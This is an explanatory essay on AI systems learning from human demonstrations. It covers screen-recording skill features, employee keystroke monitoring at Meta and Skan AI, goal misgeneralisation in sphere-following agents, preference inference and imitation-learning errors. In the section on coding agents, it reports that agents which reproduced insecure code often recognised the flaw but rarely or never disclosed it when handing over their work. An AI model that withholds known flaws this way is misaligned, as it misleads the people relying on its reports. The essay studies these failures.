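Anthropic recommends that users talk while recording, because the screen alone doesn't show why they skip a step or how they choose between two options. Users who do this are teaching, like the person in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' coffee example who stops to explain the steps.

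Anthropic does not keep the video or audio, but some screenshots remain until the user deletes the task. It warns users not to type passwords or display private conversations, because the recording captures everything on the screen.

OpenAI's *Record & Replay* describes a similar feature, in which recording continues until the user stops it. OpenAI did not initially offer the feature in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland, and its instructions don't explain why.

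### Building agents from the work of office staff

Skan AI sells software that records a company's employees and uses the results to build agents. Its customers include seven of the ten biggest US banks, according to *Skan AI raises $63m to watch staff so agents can copy them* (Dina, 2026).

Skan AI says a program "works silently" on employees' computers while they handle ordinary cases. The company then trains models on the decision rules, shortcuts and expertise that employees use. The customer combines the resulting skills with business rules and approval steps to make an agent.

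At one bank, Skan AI observed 1,500 finance professionals. It says agents built from these observations cut the cost of each transaction by 32% and will save $18 million a year. It puts average operational savings across all its customers at 30% to 40% (SiliconANGLE, 2026). These are the vendor's own figures, so they are much weaker evidence than a controlled trial.

Skan AI says it studies processes, not individuals. In *How Skan AI Protects Privacy by Design*, Garg, one of the company's founders, explains that customers choose which applications and groups of employees to include, and can permanently mask sensitive parts of the screen. The software replaces names with tokens, and only aggregated information leaves the customer's network. Garg also describes how a European insurer consulted employee representatives, commissioned a legal review and notified staff in writing before turning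 the software on.

However, the customer controls the information that could link a token back to a name, so the tokens protect employees from Skan AI and other outsiders more than from their own employer.

### Meta's recording of its employees

In April 2026 Meta began installing recording software on its US employees' computers. Reuters (2026) reported in *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* that the programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, would capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional screenshots.

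Meta said its purpose was to improve its AI models at tasks they performed poorly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. The company said it would use the data only to train models, not for performance reviews, and that it had safeguards for sensitive content.

Recordings of this kind are scarce. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the shortage of good training data as an obstacle to building agents that use computers, and uses online videos instead of recording a workforce.

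Meta initially required employees to take part in its programme that logs keystrokes to train AI. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told them there was "no option to opt out" on their work laptops, according to Privacy Guides' *Meta's Keystroke-Logging Employee AI Training Program on Pause After Internal Data Leak* (2026). More than 1,800 employees later signed a petition to scrap the programme, Business Standard reported in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

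Meta loosened the rules in June. Employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, and some would be able to opt out altogether, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*. Meta also told staff that strict controls allowed only a few engineers to access the raw data, heise online reported in *After protests* (2026).

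On 18 June, an employee discovered that staff across the company could access the recorded data, which included keystrokes, private conversations and transcriptions. Meta's first attempt to fix this failed, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 22 June that Meta was pausing the programme. Meta's assurance about access was therefore wrong, although this doesn't mean that many staff opened the data.

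The programme was still suspended in mid-September. Meta said it had not cancelled it permanently and that participation would be optional if it returned. Business Standard noted that Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any models on it. It is therefore unclear whether the recordings were useful.

### Choosing to demonstrate a task

The three cases differ mainly in how much control the observed person has.

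| | Claude's recording feature | Skan AI | Meta's programme at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to record | The user | The employer | The employer |
| What the recording covers | One session of up to about ten minutes | Ordinary work in chosen applications | Ordinary work in chosen apps and websites |
| What it produces | A skill file the user can read, edit and delete | Agents for the employer | Data for training Meta's models |

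Someone who records a single task can close private windows first and delete the recording if something goes wrong, but an employee who is recorded all day has to keep remembering that the software is there. Meta's 30-minute pause helps an employee who is about to open an immigration form, but not one who unexpectedly receives a message about a colleague's illness.

A deliberate demonstration can be better teaching material than a recording of ordinary work, because the person can state the goal and explain their decisions. A company usually has to infer both from a recording. But recording continuously also captures unusual cases that nobody would think to demonstrate, which is a strong reason to do it. For example, an insurance clerk asked to show how to process a claim would probably choose a simple one.

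A skill file is also easier to withdraw than training data, because deleting the file removes the instructions, while a model keeps what it has already learned from a deleted recording.

### What do employees stand to lose?

Meta argues that agents need real examples of how people use computers, and that employees can provide them just by doing their jobs. Bosworth described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. If that works, employees could spend less time on forms and menus.

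Meta employees feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that they were helping to train their replacements. That fear is reasonable in the longer term, since Meta's stated aim was to build agents that perform work tasks autonomously. Reuters reported in April that Meta planned to start laying off 10% of its workforce on 20 May, but the recordings had only just begun, so they are very unlikely to have produced agents to replace those workers.

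Recording also affects people who don't work for the company. Malwarebytes' *Meta pauses controversial employee-tracking program after security review* (2026) lists Gmail and Google's chat service among the tools the programme covered. Someone who emailed a Meta employee could therefore appear in the data without knowing. Making the programme optional for employees wouldn't solve this, because an employee can't consent on behalf of everyone who writes to them. Someone recording a skill for Claude could also capture another person's message if it pops up on screen, although a short recording makes this less likely.

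A detailed record of someone's work could also be used to profile them, since it shows how fast they work, when they take breaks and how often they correct themselves. Meta and Skan AI say they don't use their systems to assess individuals, but a later manager could change that policy while the data still exists. Collecting less data, or deleting it soon, would protect workers better.

Employees may not be entirely free to refuse even an optional programme. During layoffs, some might take part because they worry about how refusing would look. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, told Reuters that awareness of surveillance shifts power towards the employer.

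### What does the law allow?

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law sets no limit on worker surveillance. She said state laws require, at most, that employers tell workers in broad terms that they are being monitored.

De Stefano thought European law would probably prohibit monitoring like Meta's, and that such monitoring would probably violate the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. This is an expert's opinion, not a ruling on Meta's programme, which covered only US employees.

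Countries restrict different kinds of workplace monitoring. Italy bans electronic monitoring to track employees' productivity, so an employer there might argue that collecting data to train AI is a different purpose. That argument would be less useful in Germany. Courts there have allowed employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional circumstances, such as when they suspect a serious crime, and teaching an AI model to use dropdown menus is unlikely to qualify.

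## Why might a watcher end up pursuing the wrong agent's goal?

Recording software learns from whoever is at the keyboard, and a home robot learns from whoever is in the room. Suppose a robot watching a woman set the table also sees her two-year-old carrying forks out to the sandpit to bury them. The robot might adopt the child's goal and start burying forks too, or it might help the wrong person by holding the door open for the child. It could also help the right person do something harmful, such as taking the neighbour's chairs for her guests without asking.

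These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. In the clearest experiment, an agent took direction from whichever partner it was given.

### An agent that learned by following

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, trained an agent to learn from a partner in a simulated 3D world (*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022). The agent used *social learning*, meaning that it watched the partner to do its own task better rather than to help the partner.

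Each world contains several coloured spheres, which the agent has to visit in a particular order, over and over again. The order changes from one episode to the next, and nobody tells the agent what it is. The scoring works like this:

- The first sphere always earns a point.
- Each later sphere earns a point if it is the right one.
- A wrong sphere costs a point, and the agent has to start the order again from there.
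- Going straight back to the previous sphere earns nothing.

The order counts in either direction. With five spheres, an order picked at random has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

During training, the partner was an expert program scripted to follow the correct order. The expert disappeared for part of the time, so the agent scored higher if it remembered the route. The agent learned from its own score through reinforcement learning and also practised predicting the expert's position.

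The later journal version, *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* (2023), defines *cultural transmission* as how far an agent can improve its score during and after the expert's presence. The researchers measured it as follows:

transmission = ½ × (F − A)/E + ½ × (H − A)/E

Here E is the expert's score. F is the agent's score when the expert stays throughout, H is its score when the expert leaves halfway, and A is its score without the expert. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0. One that follows perfectly but remembers nothing gets about 0.75, and one that also remembers the route gets about 1. The trained agent reached 0.85 in new worlds with four spheres and no obstacles, where the expert was a replay of a person's movements.

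The agent also copied the expert's direction around the spheres in every correct lap it completed across 1,000 trials, even though both directions are equally good.

### What happened when the partner was wrong

Bhoopchand and colleagues also gave the agent a partner that took a wrong route and then disappeared. The agent followed the partner, then repeated the wrong route alone.

Rohin Shah and colleagues studied this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They replaced the expert that an agent had learned to follow with an "anti-expert", which visits spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed the anti-expert and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random.

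An agent that moves at random or stands still usually scores 0 or 1, because it rarely reaches more than one sphere. An agent that is good at following can score much lower if it follows a bad partner. With five spheres, a partner that always skips the next one, as if drawing a five-pointed star, goes to the wrong sphere every time after the first. An agent that follows this partner to ten spheres scores 1 − 9 = −8, compared with 10 if it followed an expert.

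According to the *Goal Misgeneralization* website, the agent observes its own rewards, so in principle it could easily have detected that it was visiting the wrong spheres.

### Why the penalties made no difference

In training, the expert always visited the right spheres, so an agent trying to visit those spheres and an agent trying to follow the expert would have taken the same route and earned the same reward. The expert's absences didn't separate the two goals either, because repeating its route still earned full reward. Training therefore did not favor the intended goal over the one the agent learned, which DeepMind (2022) describes as "follow the red agent".

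The penalties came too late to correct this. The agent's neural network stopped changing after training, so a penalty was just another observation. To respond sensibly, the agent would have had to learn during training that a penalty can mean its partner is wrong. It had no chance to learn this because its training partner was always right.

The training schedule may have contributed. In an early experiment in a small, flat world, the agent learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and finally to work out the order by trial and error without the expert. Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted an agent that was good at learning from others, so in later experiments they kept making the tasks harder, which stopped the agent from reaching that last stage. An agent that had learned to experiment might have abandoned the anti-expert, but they didn't test this.

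The agent coped much better with a clumsy partner. Although it had trained only with near-perfect experts, it could learn and remember the route when up to 30% of the expert's movements were random. At 50%, it could still succeed by following the expert while it was there. Following a clumsy expert works because it is still heading for the right spheres, whereas the anti-expert moves competently towards the wrong ones. Testing a watcher only with partners who make random errors would therefore miss this failure.

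This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal that matched the intended one during training. The reward function was correct, and the agent collected so many penalties because it was still good at finding its way to spheres. If it had forgotten how to get around obstacles, it would have got stuck and scored about 0.

### Does this happen in language models?

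One of the researchers wrote in an online discussion, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, that this failure had involved "no coaxing at all", unlike some examples they had built on purpose.

The same comment lists InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, as another example that arose without researchers trying to produce it. The model sometimes gave informative answers to harmful questions. This is goal misgeneralisation if the people who rated its answers in training would have preferred a refusal, because the model then learned the wrong goal from correct ratings. If they would have approved of the answers, the problem was in the ratings.

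InstructGPT wasn't watching a partner, though, so it is only indirect evidence about watchers. The sphere experiments used a small network trained from scratch on one kind of game, and they don't show whether a current language model would keep following a partner when doing so lowered its score. Unlike the sphere agent, a language model can read an instruction to visit the spheres in the right order. This may make the failure less likely, but the model would still have to follow the instruction rather than its partner's example.

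### Would a mixture of partners help?

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training the agent with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, so that it learns whom to follow and when to explore by itself. Neither they nor Shah and colleagues tested this hypothesis on the sphere task.

*Goal Misgeneralization* tested more varied training in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player collects a coin while dodging enemies. When the coin was always at the far right of the level, the agent learned to run right and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Another agent, trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, went for the coin wherever it was, even in parts of the level where it had never seen one.

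A little variety was enough here, so a few unreliable partners might be enough in the sphere task. But the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate. The designer of a household robot would have to think of a case like the child with the forks before including it in the robot's training.

An earlier experiment used a more varied group of partners. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a flat version of the sphere game in which agents lost 1.5 points for a wrong move. Each agent turned from red to blue as it earned points and back to red after a penalty, so a learner could see who was doing well. The learners often let the expert try different orders and take the penalties, and followed it only once it had found the right order.

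The researchers then moved the learners to a maze that also contained experts and, in one test, two agents that moved at random. The learners still did better than agents trained alone or by behaviour cloning. But a random agent is easier to ignore than an anti-expert, which walks purposefully to the wrong place. Ndousse and colleagues left the study of experts with different goals to future work, so their results don't show that the learners would have ignored an anti-expert.

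Mixing solo practice into training made learners less dependent on others. A learner that always trained with experts gradually became worse at the task when alone. When the researchers changed its training to 75% solo and 25% with experts, it could still do the task both alone and with experts. Such practice would let a watcher rely on its own skills when its partner is wrong, provided it notices the error.

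### Choosing whom to copy

A designer can also build in a rule for judging partners rather than leave the agent to discover one. Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, did this for a learner that chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The learner sees the other agents' choices but not their payoffs, and some of them may have different goals.

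The method amounts to giving each agent a score and following the one with the highest:

score of agent i = Σ P(a) × qᵢ(a)^(1/c)

P(a) is the probability that option a is best for the learner, based on the learner's own results. qᵢ(a) is how often agent i has recently chosen option a, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The learner also scores itself, using P in place of q.

Suppose there are three options, c is ½, and the learner's results so far give the options probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The scores are then:

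| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Always chooses the first option | 0.60 |
| The learner itself | 0.24 |
| Chooses at random | 0.11 |
| Always chooses the third option | 0.10 |

The learner therefore follows the agent that always chooses the first option. If the learner's own results later favour the third option, that agent's score will fall. The sphere agent's trust in a partner did not depend on its own rewards in this way.

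The rule is weakest at the start, when the learner knows very little. If all three options seem equally likely to be best, any agent that always makes the same choice scores 0.33 and the learner scores only 0.11. The learner can therefore follow an agent that always makes the same wrong choice. In one experiment, the learner often followed an agent that always took the second-best option, but stopped once it was confident about which option was best.

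Mirzaei and colleagues tested the method with ten options. When the only other agent chose at random or always took the worst option, the learner did about as well as it would have alone. It also picked out one useful agent from a group that included three agents that always chose the worst option and two that chose at random. Two older methods, which assume that other agents are generally worth copying, did badly in that group. However, one of them did better than the new method when the partner was perfect, at least until the researchers adjusted the new method's settings, so being suspicious of a good partner can make a learner do worse.

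People also consider what others want when they choose whom to copy. In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023) asked 150 adults to collect coloured gems in an online grid world. Participants first watched two simulated agents, one of which valued the gems as they did. In later rounds, participants chose a path with some information missing.

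| What participants didn't know | Share who followed the agent with matching preferences |
|---|---|
| Where the gems were | 88% in both rounds |
| What a new set of gems was worth | 69%, then 76% |
| What new gems were worth, with two new agents to follow | 66%, then 53% |

In the last row, participants' only evidence that a new agent shared their preferences was that it had made the same choices as the agent that did. The 53% is no better than chance, perhaps because some people were curious about the gem they hadn't tried. Many participants also said they had chosen at random, so these figures may understate how well attentive people can do this.

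An AI agent could use inverse planning to work out what each partner wants, then copy only those whose goals suit its own task. If it had compared the anti-expert's route with its own rewards, it would have recognized the anti-expert as a bad partner.

### Choosing whom to help

Rules for choosing whom to copy can work badly for choosing whom to help. A robot that helped whoever seemed most successful would neglect the beginner who needs it most. A robot whose only goal is to help also can't look for people whose goals resemble its own, because it has no other goals to compare with theirs. Watching the woman and her child may show the robot what each of them wants, but someone has to tell it which of them to help.

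Training could still lead a robot to help the wrong person. If it has trained only with its owner in the room, helping the owner and helping whoever is present earn the same reward. The robot might learn to help whoever is present, and later help a burglar. This is a prediction from the sphere experiment, in which following the expert and visiting the right spheres also earned the same reward, but which did not involve a helper.

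A helper should often serve several people at once. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to this case and calls the people the robot serves its *principals*. A single principal shares the robot's reward, so she has no reason to mislead it. But when there are several, the robot tries to maximize their combined reward, and each may gain by getting it to give more weight to what they want.

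Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat. Ana likes it at 20°C and Ben at 24°C. A robot watches how each sets the heating in their own room for an hour, then sets the living room for an hour. Each person's discomfort is the square of the difference between the room's temperature and the one they prefer, so the robot can minimize their total discomfort by choosing the average of the two settings.

If both are honest, the living room is at 22°C and each has a discomfort of 4. Ana can reduce hers by setting her own room to 19.2°C. That adds 0.64 of discomfort there, but it cools the living room to 21.6°C, where her discomfort is 2.56, so her total falls to 3.2. If Ben reasons the same way, they end up setting their rooms to 19°C and 25°C. The living room returns to 22°C, and each has a total discomfort of 5.

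Having to sit in a cold room limits how much Ana exaggerates. If the robot's setting lasted ten hours instead of one, and Ben was honest, she would set her own room to about 17°C. Fickinger and colleagues study this effect in a game where people first choose between options for themselves and the robot then acts for everyone. People have less incentive to mislead the robot when doing so means choosing a worse option for themselves.

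It doesn't entirely remove the incentive to behave strategically. The researchers draw on results from voting theory, which show that such behaviour is hard to rule out. For example, if there are at least three possible outcomes and any of them can win, every non-random voting rule either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting what they want. A helper with several principals therefore can't always assume that their behaviour reflects their real goals, even if it is very good at inferring goals from honest behaviour.

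### When the goal itself is harmful

A helper that identifies the right person and infers her goal correctly can still do harm by serving that goal. The driving program that Abbeel and Ng trained on "nasty" demonstrations hit other cars because that was the demonstrator's goal. In Yang and colleagues' grids, the assistant that inferred its user's goal often froze the bystander. Better goal inference would make such failures worse, because the helper would pursue the harmful goal more effectively.

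One possible remedy is to count the people affected as principals too. If having the neighbour's chairs for the evening is worth 3 to the woman and 5 to the neighbour, a robot that maximizes their combined reward leaves the chairs alone, but it takes them if they are worth 6 to her. Most people would say she should ask first in either case, so the robot also needs limits on what it may do to one person for another's benefit. Heitzig and Potham's formula, which protects the people with the least power, is one attempt to set such limits.

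The robot would also need to know how much the neighbour values the chairs. It has watched the woman all evening and may have a good idea of what she wants, but it has never watched the neighbour. A helper that learns by watching will tend to know least about people it hasn't watched, even when its actions affect them.

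## Can a helper tell a mistake from a preference?

Even a helper that has watched someone for months can misunderstand her. Suppose a woman walks the long way home from work every day. She may enjoy the walk, or she may not know about the short cut through the park. A helper should show her the short cut if she doesn't know about it, but if she enjoys the walk, repeatedly sending her through the park would be a nuisance.

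More watching may only make the helper more confident in the wrong answer. The softmax model allows for random slips, but a helper that uses it may assume that she knows both routes. Suppose β is 2, the short cut is worth 1 more than the long way to someone who just wants to get home, and the long way is worth 1 more to someone who enjoys the walk. Each trip by the long way then multiplies the odds that she enjoys the walk by 7.39. Starting from 1 to 1, the odds reach about 22,000 to 1 after five trips, even if she has never noticed the park gate.

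A helper that also considers ignorance avoids this error. But it can't tell ignorance from preference by watching her walk home, because both predict the same route every day.

### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is completely general. They split behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything about how someone chooses, including what she knows, how far ahead she thinks and her biases. The helper sees only the policy, and many pairs of reward function and planner produce the same one.

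| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| As long a walk as possible | Perfectly | Takes the long way |
| To get home quickly | Well, but without knowing the short cut | Takes the long way |
| As short a walk as possible | Always picks the worst option for her goal | Takes the long way |
| Nothing in particular | Does the same thing whatever her goal | Takes the long way |

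The third row is absurd, but we can't rule it out from her behaviour. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves every action unchanged, just as multiplying two numbers by −1 leaves their product unchanged. The fourth row shows that a planner can ignore the reward function altogether, so any reward function is compatible with any behaviour.

This ambiguity is worse than the kind inverse reinforcement learning usually faces, because more observation can't resolve it. If a woman has put out two plates, she may be expecting two people or four, but the helper can find out by watching whether she fetches a third. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the helper already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Whatever the helper then does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

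### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue as follows:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour, and this takes very little extra code. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
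2. Some silly pairs are almost as simple as the behaviour. For example, the reward function could give 1 point for whatever the woman does and 0 for anything else, and the planner could pick the action with the most points.
3. A realistic pair needs a lot more information, because it has to describe her biases precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of every such effect.

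A helper that prefers simple explanations will tend to conclude that people want exactly what they do and never make mistakes. It also can't rule out the opposite of a realistic account of what a person wants and how they choose, because reversing both parts adds only a couple of minus signs to the program that describes them.

The third step is an informal argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture. Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair is written as a single character, but they would have to know the right pair first. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

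### What else a helper can use

People face the same difficulty, yet they constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them would let a helper learn the rest from data. Even assuming that people don't systematically choose what is worst for them would rule out the third row of the table.

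Knowing how someone reached a decision would also help. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob is playing as if his were stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think, judging by the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may have the opposite goal of flattering him by letting him win, and think, judging by his confidence, that she will probably lose. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show which goal she has, but only to a reader who knew what its variables stood for. If she were human, an observer could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting that would again require assumptions about people.

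Information about what a person knows can be just as useful. Suppose that after months of watching, the helper still can't tell whether the walker enjoys the long way or doesn't know about the short cut, and it gives each explanation a 50% probability. It then mentions the short cut to her. If someone who enjoys the walk would still take the long way 90% of the time, and someone who doesn't would take it 10% of the time, her next trip raises the probability of one explanation or the other to 90%.

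The helper could also ask her. Speech is behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, and a perfectly perverse person would say the opposite of what she wanted. So the helper has to assume that people usually mean what they say. That is much safer than assuming they always know the best route, although people sometimes say they are fine with something out of politeness.

A helper needs a similar assumption to learn from corrections. When a player breaks a block in the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built, the assistant can work out the right height for a wall only if it assumes that players usually remove blocks that are wrong.

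### Modelling how people go wrong

Some researchers build specific kinds of error into the model of the person. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. One example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

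They represent temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a delay of d days reduces the value of a reward like this:

value now = reward / (1 + k × d)

The number k sets how impatient the person is. If k is 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

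A "naive" person doesn't foresee such changes of mind, while a "sophisticated" one does. In a small simulated town, a naive walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. A sophisticated walker with similar preferences takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Avoiding temptation is therefore a third reason for taking a longer route, and a helper that suggested the shorter one would lead the walker past the shop they were trying to avoid.

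The model uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error. In one test, the walker ended up at a donut shop on two of three outings and took the longer route to the cafe on the third. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, whereas a model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people shown the same outings, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe.

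Both figures are close to an even split, so this test mainly shows that counting someone's choices can be misleading. A helper that is 59% sure should probably ask before acting. Evans and colleagues also measured their model against people's judgements, and people may misjudge each other.

Their other experiments show that people's explanations depend heavily on what they know about the walker. When 120 people learned that the walker knew the town and had gone to the cafe before, they rated temptation as the best explanation for both routes. Another 71 people, who got no such information and wrote their own explanations, mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. Some thought, for example, that the walker on the longer route had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed.

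People also fail because they don't plan far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their Sequential Inverse Plan Search on a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key opens one door and then disappears. In one case, the agent needs two more keys to reach the blue gem but uses its only key on the first door and gets stuck. An observer that assumes every plan succeeds would have to conclude that the agent never wanted the blue gem. Their method allows for short-sighted planning, so it infers the goal when the agent unlocks the first door. A helper that inferred the same goal could bring the missing keys.

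A quarter of the way through each attempt, the new method ranked the right gem first 74% of the time. A standard method that treats mistakes as random slips scored 33%, no better than guessing, because it couldn't finish its calculations for a maze that large. When the researchers gave the standard method an unfair advantage by letting it see the whole attempt beforehand, it scored 44% at the same stage and reached 80% later, while the new method stayed at 74%.

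Eight people also guessed the goals in ten attempts, six of them inefficient or failed. The new method's probabilities correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the standard method with its advantage. Eight people is a very small sample, but the method also recognized real players' goals well, ranking the right gem first 79% of the time.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to both models, because both start from assumptions about how people go wrong. But they do show that fairly ordinary assumptions can be enough to tell a mistake from a preference in small worlds with a few possible goals. A helper that accounts only for temptation and short-sighted planning could still misread someone who was distracted or in pain.

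### How copying multiplies small errors

An agent that copies a person doesn't have to explain their behaviour, but it also can't leave out their mistakes. If the person takes a long route, behaviour cloning trains the agent to take it too, whether they prefer that route or chose it by mistake.

The copier also adds errors of its own, and these can multiply. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a copier that makes the wrong choice with probability ε in situations the expert would encounter. Over a task of T steps, its expected cost obeys this limit, where each step costs between 0 and 1:

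cost of copier ≤ cost of expert + T² × ε

Errors can grow with the square of the task's length because one mistake can lead to many more. After a wrong turn, the copying agent may be in a situation missing from its training data, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A longer task gives it more chances to make the first mistake and more steps to get wrong afterwards.

If a copier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping at each step and gets every step after a slip wrong, it makes about 0.2 mistakes on average in a 20-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. The longer task has ten times as many steps but about 90 times as many mistakes. If the copier could recover at once from every slip, it would average 0.2 mistakes in the longer task.

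More demonstrations don't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart around a track floating in space by copying a human driver. Training on more laps didn't improve its driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from mistakes. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the program copying it often got stuck against one.

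Their remedy, called DAgger, lets the copier make its own mistakes:

1. Train the copier on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the copier do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the copier and repeat from step 2.

After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. But DAgger takes a lot of the expert's time, since each round added about 1,000 situations. It also corrects only the copier's mistakes, so if the expert has a bad habit, the copier learns it more thoroughly.

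### When more information makes a copier worse

An agent that copies people can also learn the right action for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded driver's actions well, but on the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian in front of it. An identical network whose video leaves out the dashboard has to learn to brake for the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

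De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier experiment, in which other researchers trained two copiers in a realistic driving game. One copier also received a record of where the car had just been.

| | With record | Without record |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Times someone had to intervene | 2.9 | 1.3 |
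| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The copier that had a record of the car's movements predicted the expert's actions better but drove much worse. The record shows what the driver did a moment ago, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Testing only on recorded demonstrations would miss it, because the copier that drives worse gets the higher score on them.

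Household robots can make similar errors. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and then fail when someone moves the bowl.

To find out which facts matter, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of them. They then compare subsets, either by asking the expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions or by trying them out and counting the rewards. Other researchers use extra information from the demonstrator. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses records of where people looked to train the copier to attend to the same things. But according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), nobody has shown that the specialized fixes carry over from one form of the problem to another, and repeatedly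 asking the expert is general but demands a lot of the expert.

### Is it house style or a bug?

Language models contain far more information about good practice than these copiers did, but they also reproduce flaws. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), seven older models completed code at places where programmers had made errors. About 44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to the programmers' original bugs.

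Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested much newer coding agents in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They took 20 places in real software projects where a security flaw had once existed, deleted the code and asked each agent to rewrite it. Each task came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The agent's code passed if the project still compiled and an input known to trigger the old flaw no longer triggered it.

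GPT-5.6 Sol passed 91% of the time when the surrounding code was secure and 42% of the time when it was insecure. Across five agents, the average drop was 35 percentage points. Since nothing else differed between the versions, this is strong evidence that the surrounding code caused the drop, at least for flaws of this kind.

The agents usually had the knowledge to avoid these flaws. When the researchers asked three of the agents to review the insecure code they had just written, those agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. When asked to explain their choices, they cited similar insecure code elsewhere in the project about 77% of the time. Yet when handing over their work, two of the five agents rarely mentioned the possible flaw, and the other three never did.

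A coding agent has to decide whether a pattern in someone's code is a preference or a mistake, much like the helper watching the walker. Matching a project's naming and layout is usually right, but the agents also left out safety checks when the existing code lacked them. Instructions changed how much they copied.

| Instruction to the agent | Drop caused by insecure surroundings, in percentage points |
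|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 |
| Either a warning about existing bugs or a general security reminder | 11 to 32 |

In a separate set of tasks, agents wrote new web applications next to existing ones. When warned about existing bugs, they also benefited less from secure examples than when told to follow the existing style. The warning seems to have made them rely less on existing code in general, rather than helping them pick out the bad parts. Sun and colleagues suggest adding a review after the agent finishes writing, which seems promising because the agents often recognized their own flaws.

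### Filtering what an agent remembers

Some agents keep records of past tasks and use them as examples. If a record contains an error, the agent may repeat the error and save the result as a new example. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found this with a driving agent. Saving records selectively reduces the problem, but some bad records get saved even when people check them.

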